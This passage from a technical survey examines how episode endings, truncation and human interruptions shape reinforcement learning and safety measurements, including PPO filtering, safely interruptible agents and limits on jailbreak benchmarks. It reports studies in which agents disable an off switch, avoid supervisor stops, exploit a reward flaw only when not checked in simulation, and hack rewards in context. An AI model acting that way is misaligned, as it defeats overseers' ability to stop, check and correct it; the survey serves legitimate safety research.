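where the sum covers only finished responses. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Since m is a fraction, the quotient rule gives

∇m = (1/p) Σ R(τ)∇π(τ) − (m/p)∇p

The probability of finishing is the sum of π(τ) over finished responses, so ∇p = Σ ∇π(τ). Substituting this gives

∇m = (1/p) Σ (R(τ) − m)∇π(τ)

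Now ∇π(τ) equals π(τ)∇log π(τ), and π(τ)/p is the probability of τ among finished responses. Therefore

∇m = average over finished responses of (R(τ) − m)∇log π(τ)

Ignoring clipping, the right-hand side is the update PPO makes when it trains the actor only on finished responses and the critic predicts m. A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict m. Removing unfinished responses from both networks' training data therefore makes PPO maximise the average reward *given completion*, an objective that does not reward the model for finishing.

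Two policies illustrate the problem. Suppose a truncated response scores 0:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes within the limit | 90% | 20% |
| Average reward when finished | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average reward over all responses | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Objective when both networks are filtered | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Policy A earns two and a half times as much reward overall, but policy B scores higher on the filtered objective. Training lowers the probability of finished responses that score below average, but does not penalise responses that run past the limit. The average score among finished responses can therefore rise simply because fewer poor attempts finish.

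The derivation treats a whole response as one action. In practice, PPO uses a critic that makes a prediction at every token, so the result may not hold exactly.

### What happened in training

Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 200 programming problems that allow partial credit. They first trained it to imitate 347 solutions by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Each batch had 512 responses, 32 for each of 16 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. For the first 30 steps, they trained only the critic.

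When both networks were filtered, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. A plot of only the finished responses' reward would have made this failing run look successful.

Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three versions filtered only the actor's data, while the critic kept learning from every response, including the truncated ones and their low scores.

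The mathematics explains why this helps. The critic now predicts V, the average over all responses, instead of m. The actor's update becomes

∇m + (m − V)∇log p

The extra term makes finishing more likely whenever finished responses have a higher average score than all responses together. Its weight is the difference between these averages, which is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for policy A and 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 for policy B. The term therefore favours finishing more strongly as truncation becomes more common.

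The ∇log p term is still weaker than it should be. If truncated responses score 0, an update that maximised the overall reward would give this term the full weight m. Filtering the actor's data multiplies that weight by the truncated share, reducing it to m/10 for policy A and 4m/5 for policy B. The error matters little when truncation is rare, because truncated responses then hardly affect the overall reward.

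The same reasoning applies to GRPO, where the group average replaces the critic. In the earlier group of four, suppose the program masks the truncated response but still counts its reward of −1 in the average. The three finished responses have advantages of 1, 1 and −1, which average +0.33, so the update favours finishing. If the program also drops the truncated response from the average, the advantages become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, which average zero, so the update no longer favours finishing. Programs that offer "overlong filtering" can differ on whether they drop the response from the average.

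### EasyPPO's other changes

Filtering only the actor's data did not make training stable. On the programming problems, truncation jumped and reward dropped around step 160. On maths problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, PPO with actor-only filtering at first improved as fast as PPO without filtering but later collapsed. Filtering the data for both networks again led to more truncation and lower scores. Filtering therefore did not help PPO at this limit, although it had clearly helped at the same limit in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which used GRPO and a different model. This suggests that the effect of filtering depends on more than the token limit.

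Zhou and colleagues traced the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training. Some prompts get similar scores every time, while others get widely varying ones, partly because some responses finish and others do not. They show that the typical squared size of the critic's update for a prompt is proportional to

(prediction error)² + variance of the returns

As the critic improves, its error shrinks but the variance of the returns remains. A prompt whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 then contributes nine times as much variance as one with a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the critic's predictions for both may already be as accurate as possible.

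EasyPPO combines actor-only filtering with two changes to the critic:

- It divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's returns, which makes the noise from different prompts about equal. A minimum value keeps prompts with nearly identical scores from getting enormous weights.
- It splits each batch into four smaller ones for the critic. PPO scales down any update that is too large, and a single extreme response can cause this for everything in its batch. With 128 responses per batch instead of 512, it affects fewer of them.

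The researchers compared the result with ordinary PPO and two recent variants, VAPO and HL-Gauss PPO, neither of which filters truncated responses. The tests were FrontierCS (programming), AIME 2024 and Search-R1 (answering questions with a search engine). These are the best scores each method reached during training:

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
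| PPO with actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Every method except EasyPPO collapsed on at least one task. But the published curves show only one run per method and task, so differences as small as the 1.46 points on AIME could be due to chance. The evidence that EasyPPO is more stable is somewhat better, because the researchers repeated the comparison with PPO with actor-only filtering on FrontierCS. They ran each method three times, with different starting points for the critic. Two of the three actor-only runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

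### Continuing the response later

A training program can also keep an unfinished response and let the model continue it. Moonshot AI used such "partial rollouts" to train Kimi k1.5 without regenerating long responses. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) also trained the policy on responses that were still incomplete.

Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training. Ordinarily, a training step can't finish until the longest response in the batch is complete. They set a maximum response length of 24,000 tokens but let the model write at most 8,000 tokens of a response per training step. New prompts then replace the finished responses, while unfinished ones continue in the next step. The policy learns from the new tokens straight away.

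An unfinished response has no score, so the method needs another way to judge its tokens. It relies on the critic, and assumes that one more token would not change the critic's estimate:

V(s_l) = V(s_{l−1})

where l is the position of the cut. With no reward yet and γ = 1, the advantage δ at the last token is then 0 + V(s_l) − V(s_{l−1}) = 0, so the cut itself counts neither for nor against the response. Earlier tokens get credit if the critic's estimate rose after them. With λ = 0.95, generalised advantage estimation looks ahead about 20 tokens, so for most of an unfinished response it makes little difference where the cut falls. The method can also leave out the last few tokens before the cut, whose advantages are the noisiest.

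The critic learns only from finished responses and their actual scores. This resembles the filtering that went wrong in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but here an unfinished response is left out only until it finishes. The critic's data may still include too many short responses in the first few steps, because those finish first.

Qwen2.5-32B trained this way scored 62% on AIME 2024, compared with 60% for VAPO and 50% for DAPO. Training took 60% less time than ordinary PPO to reach a similar score. Responses were also longer than with ordinary PPO, so the 8,000-token cut did not teach the model to be brief. The method only postpones the original problem, because a response that reaches 24,000 tokens still has to stop.

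### Why bootstrapping does not carry over simply

For robots, the standard correction is partial-episode bootstrapping, which adds the critic's estimate of the reward that would have come after the time-out. Fan and colleagues' assumption is a form of this correction. It is harder to apply at the final token limit.

GRPO has no critic, so it has no value estimate to add when a response is truncated. PPO does have a critic, but a truncated response has usually earned no reward, so its target would consist entirely of the critic's estimate. A robot, by contrast, has usually earned some reward before its time-out.

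The critic's value estimate at the cutoff would also lack evidence. If no response ever continues past 32,768 tokens, the critic is never trained on the scores that longer responses would get. Fan and colleagues avoid this at their 8,000-token cuts because the responses continue and eventually get real scores.

The correction could even discourage the model from answering. Suppose the critic estimates that unfinished text has a 60% chance of leading to a right answer, but only half of the model's finished answers are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the model would earn 0.6 for running into the limit and 0.5 on average for answering. Unlike a robot that is meant to keep walking past its time limit, a language model has to finish its response before anyone can use it.

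EasyPPO therefore does almost the reverse of the correction for robots. It trains the critic on the grader's low score, as if the response had really ended at the token limit, and leaves the truncated response out of the actor's update. This suits a limit that will also apply when people use the model. If the limit will be higher in use, the low score is too pessimistic, and the more direct remedy is to raise the training limit or let the response continue.

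## Agents that delay an ending, and incentives that cross episodes

An agent can often influence when an episode ends. It may put off finishing a task, or avoid situations where a person tends to stop it. Resets should confine the effects of its actions to a single episode, but they do not always.

### The robot arm that would not finish

In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to stack boxes. An episode ended when all the boxes required at that stage were in place, or when it reached a time limit. The algorithm learned from a fixed window of 50 steps for one box and 100 for two.

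At first the arm never finished, so each window held exactly one episode. As the arm improved, its episodes became shorter than the window, so a window could contain the end of one episode and the start of another. In the two-box stage, the arm placed the first box and then used the second to push it out of position. According to the paper, this delayed the low rewards at the start of a new episode, when the boxes were far from their targets and every step brought a penalty for distance.

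The window and the episode can conflict, as in this example with invented numbers. In each episode, the arm loses 6 points on each of the first 25 steps, then earns a 20-point bonus for placing the first box. It loses 2 points on each later step. At step 50, it can place the second box for another 20 points, or stall.

| | Place the second box | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Total for one episode | −160 | −280 |
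| Total for a 100-step window | −320 | −280 |

Finishing gives the agent a higher score for the episode but a lower one for the window, because it leads to a second start, which loses points. With a bonus of 50 points per box, finishing also gives the higher score for the window, −200 compared with −250.

Anca and colleagues also used a larger bonus as their remedy. When they made it too large, the arm threw the boxes towards their targets without building a tower.

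Their explanation is incomplete. PPO normally restarts its advantage sum at every termination, so penalties in a new episode cannot count against the action that ended the old one. The explanation works only if some reward leaked across the reset, for example through one of the software faults described earlier. Otherwise the arm must have stalled for another reason. Perhaps it had not yet learned to place the second box reliably.

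### When a person ends the episode

People stop robots that are about to cause damage. The software can record the stop as a termination or a truncation, or leave that step out of the data.

For example, a delivery robot might choose between a short cut, which gives an immediate reward of 3, and a corridor, which gives an immediate reward of 1. Half the time, the short cut is clear and leads to a state worth 100. Otherwise its floor is wet, and the robot reaches a state worth 40, where a supervisor always stops it. The corridor leads to a state worth 60. These state values assume that nobody intervenes, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

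| Record of the stop | Value of the short cut | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 3 + 0.99 × (50 + 0) = 52.5 | 60.4 |
| Truncation | 3 + 0.99 × (50 + 20) = 72.3 | 60.4 |
| Left out | 3 + 0.99 × 100 = 102 | 60.4 |

Treating the supervisor's stops as truncations gives the correct value for the task without stops, although the critic still has to extrapolate the value of the wet floor. If stops are treated as terminations, the robot takes the worse route to avoid the supervisor. Leaving the stops out of the data makes the short cut look better than it is, because only the lucky trips remain. The robot would then choose the short cut even over a third route worth 90.

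A supervisor may also know something that the reward function omits, for instance that the robot frightens visitors. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* therefore combines truncation with an explicit penalty. The learning target is −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 otherwise.

An agent can learn to avoid being stopped without learning to do the task. In one of that paper's experiments, a program acting as the supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground instead of landing. An agent trained with the paper's own method, which also keeps the agent close to a policy it had learned beforehand, did land.

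Real supervisors are harder to learn from. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through three tasks, producing about 200,000 transitions. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but its prospects had stopped improving or had worsened over the preceding steps. A penalty on the last action alone would therefore often fall on the wrong action.

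The exact position of the boundary also matters. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to erase a whiteboard, partly from human takeovers. People had to adjust to the robot's position before they could correct its mistake. The success rate was 65% when the penalty was placed after this adjustment and 50% when it was placed at the start of the takeover. With the earlier boundary, the algorithm treated the adjusting movements as part of the recovery.

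### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for algorithms that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets 0. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot has reason to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

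Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

INT(π) = θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it must follow while interrupted. I is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation and sets how likely an interruption is. The factor θ limits that probability so that the agent can still explore.

An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, for every I and π_INT, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 while the agent still learns to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. More precisely, in the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, the gap in value between its own policy and the best uninterrupted policy must shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

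Q-learning meets this definition and Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not. Both learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, but they use different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all next actions
- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

When an operator forces the agent's next action, Sarsa's target includes the consequences of that action, whereas Q-learning's target uses the best available action even if the agent was forced to take a different one.

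Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions affect Sarsa and Q-learning differently, using an example with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for 0.9 points per step or move to the second for 1 point. In the second, it can earn 1 point per step, but an operator may force it back to the first for 0 points. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the value of moving drops below 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and stays in the first state, where it isn't interrupted, while Q-learning still learns to move.

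Sarsa needs only a small change. When it calculates the target, it must draw the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced.

The proofs assume a finite environment in which every state remains reachable and the agent keeps trying every action. They also assume that an interruption replaces the agent's action and the task then continues. If the software instead records the interruption as a termination, a Q-learning agent can learn to avoid interruptions, like the delivery robot.

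Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because the warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, which an agent should prepare for.

### The same indifference can cause harm

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four algorithms on two small grids. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. One of the four algorithms, evolution strategies, searches directly for policies with a high total reward.

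| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well on both grids. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores damage to its own abilities. Designers can get good behaviour on both grids only if they can present the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's stops as changes to the agent's actions.

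A third test gave the agent a choice between a simulated task and a real one. Both had a flaw in the reward that the agent could exploit for 1 extra point. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and aborted the attempt if the agent exploited the flaw in simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that completed the simulated task properly and exploited the flaw in the real one. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both tasks, so the supervisor caught it every time. Q-learning's lower reward made the flaw visible, and Langlois and Everitt consider this outcome safer.

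### Learning what an observer dislikes

For some tasks, an agent should learn from being stopped. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a passenger who puts up with a few mistakes by a self-driving car but eventually ends the ride. Their *Termination Markov Decision Process* gives each action in each state a hidden cost c. The probability of a stop at step h is

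1/(1 + e^(b − C)), where C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h

and b sets the observer's initial tolerance. With b = 4 and a cost of 1 per mistake, the probability per step is about 2% before any mistakes, 50% after four and 88% after six. A stop counts as a termination.

This observer responds to the whole history, as the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study did. An agent that sees only the current state cannot tell how much patience the observer has left. Tennenholtz and colleagues' method, TermPG, estimates the hidden costs from when stops do and do not occur, then includes their running total in what the agent observes. It also multiplies future value by the estimated probability that the episode continues. While the costs are uncertain, it uses the lowest of three estimates, which encourages exploration.

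A proof for a simplified version of the method shows that the total reward lost relative to the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero.

They tested TermPG itself in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins. In the other, five people had marked 512 points at which they would end a ride, and a model trained on these judgements played the passenger. The scores are average driving rewards over five runs:

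| Method | Coins | Model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy training | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Standard, with a fixed penalty per stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Standard, with memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the adjustment to future value | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG with an added penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Memory alone did not help, although in principle it gave the agent all the information it needed. TermPG earned more driving reward despite the stops, but the scores do not directly measure whether passengers would have liked the ride.

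The method gives the agent an incentive to avoid stops, which is the incentive Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. The incentive is useful when the car can avoid a stop only by driving better, as in the game. If the car could also lock the stop button, the same training would reward it for doing so.

### Effects that survive a reset

Resets do not remove every incentive to influence later episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

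| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should learn to defect. Each step is in effect a one-step episode, except that the previous action still affects the current reward. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because it has then learned to give up current reward for later reward.

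Agents given ordinary policy training almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often failed. Each agent's learning rule still took no account of the future, but the outer loop selected agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

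Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. The cause was a correlation in its data between each action and the previous one, since an agent tends to repeat itself. If both previous actions are equally common, defecting earns an average reward of 0 and cooperating earns −0.5. But if 90% of the examples of each action follow the same action, defecting averages −0.4 and cooperating −0.1, so cooperating looks better. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

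The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next agent in that copy, so the outer loop no longer favours the agent that cooperated. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to its normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents.

The remedy did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendations, where showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic and could change how likely the user was to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The effects of articles on users were built into the simulation, so the results show that an outer loop can exploit such effects, but not how strong they are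 in real services.

A reset removes the incentive to influence later episodes only if it restores everything the agent can change. This is easy in a robot simulator, but a news service cannot return its readers to their earlier state. A language-model agent may likewise leave files that a later session reads.

### From toy tasks to larger systems

The experiments on interruptions and later episodes used small environments, and the theorems rest on strong assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong address the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can meet the weaker version of their definition. No real computer could run this agent. The proof shows that resistance to shutdown does not follow from intelligence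 alone, but it provides little evidence about how today's models behave.

An agent's experience with an off switch also affects whether it learns to disable it. In a gridworld from *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent trained without interruptions never lost reward to a stop button and never learned to disable it. When a person later pressed the button 50 times, the agent's total reward dropped from 9,967 to 5,655, but it still did not disable the button. A language model, by contrast, can learn about off switches from text before anyone uses one on it.

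*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post by one of Krueger's team, proposes trying the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. Researchers could explain the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The post argues that it would be better to fine-tune the model on the game with rewards for the current step only, and that continued cooperation would then be a serious warning sign. A commenter objects that the model might just be imitating a character who plans ahead. One suggested check is to present the game in an invented language, far from anything in the training data.

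Language models can also affect their own later inputs without further training, because their outputs can change the world and so change what they read next. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model pursuing an objective through this loop can create harmful side effects. Shuffling training environments would not prevent this, because the loop runs while the model is in use.

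## How episode rules change safety results

The rules that end an episode affect how researchers measure safety as well as how agents learn. An early ending can improve a safety score even when the behaviour is no better, because the agent has less time to break a rule. For example, a robot can't exceed a speed limit after it has fallen over, and a language model that has run out of tokens can't write anything else that a grader might object to.

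### Cost per episode

In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a *cost* as well as a reward. The cost counts unsafe events, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost within a limit.

Suppose a benchmark measures safety by the total cost of each episode, with a time limit of 1,000 steps. Policy A incurs an average cost of 0.02 per step and walks until the time limit, for a total of 20. Policy B incurs 0.1 per step but falls over at step 100, which ends the episode with a total of 10. B looks twice as safe as A, although its cost per step is five times as high. If B started again after every fall, it would incur a cost of 100 over the 1,000 steps in which A incurs 20.

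The ranking also depends on the time limit:

| Time limit | Cost of policy A | Cost of policy B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2 | 10 | A |
| 500 steps | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 1,000 steps | 20 | 10 | B |
| 1,500 steps | 30 | 10 | B |

With a budget of 25, A passes under a 1,000-step limit but fails under a 1,500-step limit, even though its behaviour is the same. Discounting can also change the ranking. At γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the discounted totals are 2.0 for A and 6.3 for B, so A looks safer again.

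### What current benchmarks count

Many researchers use tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In its speed tasks, the cost is 1 on every step where the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. Other tasks assign a cost when the agent touches a pillar or enters a hazardous area.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the speed tasks with four robots whose episodes end if they fall, and sets a budget of 25 steps over the speed limit per episode. A robot that falls after 25 steps can break the limit on every step and stay within the budget, while one that lasts 1,000 steps can break it on only 2.5% of them.

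This problem does not arise in every task. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) notes that episodes in HalfCheetah, Swimmer and all of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks do not end on failure, so they always run to the time limit. Costs per episode are then comparable between policies, though not necessarily between tasks. The paper lists a limit of 500 steps for one task and 1,000 for four others. A budget of 25 would allow violations on 5% of steps in the 500-step task and 2.5% in the others.

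When costs are given per step, their total depends on the length of a step, as it does for rewards. At a cost of 1 per step, half a second of speeding adds up to 25 with 20-millisecond steps and 50 with 10-millisecond steps.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks. The paper defines the safety constraint on discounted cost but estimates it from the undiscounted cost per episode, averaged over 128 episodes. It counts a policy as safe if that average is below 25. The two measures can differ widely. At γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.2 on every step has a discounted cost of about 20, but its undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps is 200.

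Their summary reports the number of tasks where each method earned the highest reward of any safe method, and the percentage of tasks where it was safe. In a task that ends when the robot falls, policy B would probably earn too little reward to rank first, but it would still count as safe.

Plots of cost over time can hide the same problem. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) plots the running total of cost in 40 episodes per task and highlights the four worst. Each line stays flat after the episode terminates, so a flat line can mean that the agent is behaving safely or that its episode is over. Marking the end of each episode would distinguish the two cases. The paper also shows why researchers should keep results for individual episodes. For one comparison, it could plot only the average cost because the training library's logs did not contain the cost of each episode, which is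 needed to study the worst cases.

Tomilin and colleagues varied the cost budget, which made the tasks harder or easier. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) varied how many steps the software collects from each copy of the environment before an update. Collecting more steps and running more copies both tended to raise reward, but cost stayed above the limit until the researchers tightened the constraint used in training.

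Neither experiment changes when an episode ends. A direct test would run the same trained policies under several time limits and report the cost per step and the share of episodes that end in a fall. Policy A would then have a cost of 0.02 per step, with 0% of episodes ending in a fall, and policy B would have a cost of 0.1 per step, with 100% ending in a fall. Fixed-length episodes would also make the totals comparable, though they can change the task.

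### How much a language model may write

Safety tests for language models often measure the *attack success rate*, the percentage of adversarial prompts that get a model to produce a specified harmful behaviour. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

where N is the number of prompts, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's response to prompt i when it generates T tokens, and c is 1 if a classifier finds behaviour y in that response and 0 otherwise. The token limit T is therefore part of what the test measures.

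HarmBench found that changing T, the number of tokens the model generates during evaluation, could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30% under the text-matching metrics of earlier work. Earlier papers had not standardised T, so their results were not comparable. HarmBench fixed T at 512 and introduced a metric that depends less on length.

Raising the token limit can raise or lower an attack's measured success rate, depending on the metric. Text-matching metrics typically search for stock refusal phrases and count an attack as successful if they find none. A longer response is more likely to contain such a phrase, perhaps in a closing warning, so the measured success rate can fall. A classifier that looks for harmful content may find more of it in a longer response, so the rate can rise. Mazeika and colleagues tested classifiers on responses in which the model first refuses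 and then complies. If the token limit cut off such a response before the model complied, even a perfect classifier would call it safe.

More recent work still uses different limits. *SEMA* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several turns, allows two small open models 300 tokens per turn and GPT-4.1-mini 500. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, gets 1,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined. If the reasoning takes 900, only 100 remain for the answer.

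*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) proposes a minimum record for such tests, including the generation settings, the versions of the model and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and whether the model produces separate reasoning. The tokenizer matters because 512 tokens can cover different amounts of text in different models.

The paper also recommends that researchers define success for each type of harm. Instructions for a dangerous activity may be harmful only if they are correct and usable, whereas a harassing message can be harmful in itself. A short token limit is therefore more likely to hide the harm from dangerous instructions than the harm from harassment.

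The record should also show whether a percentage is the share of individual answers that succeeded or the share of requests with at least one success in several attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is about 15%.

### How many turns an agent gets

For agents that use tools, the limit is usually a number of turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether training appears to help can depend on this limit. The paper measures *Pass@(K,T)*, the probability that at least one of K independent runs succeeds when each run may last at most T turns.

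With K fixed at 8, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each task's full turn limit. The prompt always told the model how many turns remained. These are the percentages for Qwen3-8B, which they trained with GRPO:

| Task | Full limit | Before training, 25% of turns | After training, 25% of turns | Before training, all turns | After training, all turns |
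|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 70 | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 10 | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 24 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 10 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

The trained model is ahead on every task with the full limit and behind on every task with a quarter of it. Three of the four reversals are only 1 to 3 points and could be noise, but the 11-point gap in programming is less likely to be. The result also depends on the training algorithm. With PPO, the trained model is behind on programming and database queries at the shorter limit but still ahead on the other two tasks.

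A tight limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but not the programming tasks, where the model submits a complete program on every turn and could in principle succeed on the first.

Zhu and colleagues found a better explanation by giving both versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same situations. In programming, the trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of them, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers had introduced a mistake. In FrozenLake, the figures were 42.8% and 65.7%. Training had mainly improved recovery from mistakes, which requires additional turns.

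A generous turn limit gives an agent time to correct some mistakes, but safety also depends on avoiding mistakes that cannot be undone. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may be unable to get the money back, however many turns it has left. A high success rate under a generous limit is therefore weak evidence that the agent takes care with each action.

The researchers' remedy, *BudgetMix*, varies the turn limit during training from 10% to 100% of the full limit and tells the model which limit applies. A run that uses up its turns without success gets a reward of zero. BudgetMix raised scores by an average of 7.5 percentage points at 25% of the turns and 4.0 points at 75%, compared with training at the full limit only, and scores at the full limit did not fall. For Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the programming score at the tightest limit rose from 31.5 to 45.5, slightly above the score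 before training.

### Different limits in training and testing

Agents also often train with tighter limits than they have in testing. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a coding agent that had at most 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context in training, but 150 turns and about 131,000 tokens in testing. A run counts as truncated if it exceeds either limit, but a solution submitted on the last allowed turn counts as complete. Unfinished attempts count as wrong.

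With ordinary GRPO, training episodes averaged 52 turns, so many of them probably reached or came close to the 60-turn limit. A test limited to 60 turns could therefore have given quite different scores from the published test, which allowed 150.

All versions of the agent had the same limits in testing, which makes the comparison fairer, but they did not all get the same help in staying within those limits. The best version had extra tools and automatic messages, including a warning, sent when turns or context ran low, to prepare and submit its solution. It solved 57.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 47.8% for ordinary GRPO. Removing all the added tools and messages lowered its score by 4.8 points, but the experiment does not show how much of that drop came from removing the warning.

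The test limit can also be looser than the training limit for some tasks and tighter for others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training limit ranged from 5 turns for answering questions with a search engine to 30 turns for household tasks in a text game. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tested every agent with 20 turns, which gave the search agents four times as many turns as in training and the household agents a third fewer. When an agent does badly in an unfamiliar environment, the changed limit is therefore one of several possible causes.

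### Scoring a run that hits the limit

In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) describe an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. An episode ends when the agent declares the task done, reports failure or abstains. It also ends after 50 actions on the screen, 70 turns of the planning model or six tool errors in a row. If the agent runs out of turns, the episode scores zero.

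Seip and colleagues list abstentions separately from turn-limit failures. The agent abstains when it cannot verify a value it needs, such as the version number of a program to install. Neither outcome completes the task, but they call for different responses because an abstention is a deliberate stop that a user can follow up, while an agent that runs out of turns may leave the task half done.

Other benchmarks score unfinished episodes differently. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) assigns each episode exactly one reason for ending. If the agent reaches a limit, the benchmark scores the state the agent left behind and includes the episode in every average. Server faults and software crashes have their own labels. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, an unfinished episode can earn partial credit.

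*PAST-Bench* (2026) scores any episode that times out or crashes as zero and does not rerun it. The benchmark lets each agent program keep its own limits, so one stops after 30 rounds or 300 seconds while another has 1,200 seconds. These two programs use the same language model, but their scores could differ because of their time limits.

Some benchmarks separate doing a task from finishing the episode properly. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), an agent must report that it has finished. If it runs out of steps first, the benchmark records a failure to report and separately measures whether the task was complete. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) labels a run "censored" if it scores zero and uses up its steps. In statistics, an observation is censored when it stops before the event of interest has happened.

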